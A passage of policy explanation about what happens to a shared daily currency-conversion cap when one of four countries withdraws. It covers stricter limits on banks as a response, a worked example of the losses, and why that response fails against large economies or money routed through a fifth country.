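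Suppose four countries agree on a shared cap of $1 million a day, and one then withdraws and lets agents convert without limit. The other three can still enforce their caps at home, but the market no longer has a $3 million maximum, because any amount can leave through the fourth.

The OECD recommendation covers such a refusal. Under it, governments should check shipments more strictly when they come from zones that don't follow the code. The three countries could do the same with money, for example by limiting each country's banks to a combined $100,000 a day from markets in the fourth. If they took three days to notice misuse, at most $900,000 could reach them through their banks in that time. The limit would hurt honest businesses in the fourth country, whose complaints might persuade its government to rejoin.

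This works best against a small country that needs access to larger markets. If the United States or China refuses, the others would lose a great deal of trade by restricting it, and some would probably make exceptions. The money could also pass through a fifth country that accepts payments from everyone, much as the bicycles passed through a zone that changed their labels. To apply the stricter limit, a bank would have to know where the money started, and the records that show this may be in the country that refused to share them.
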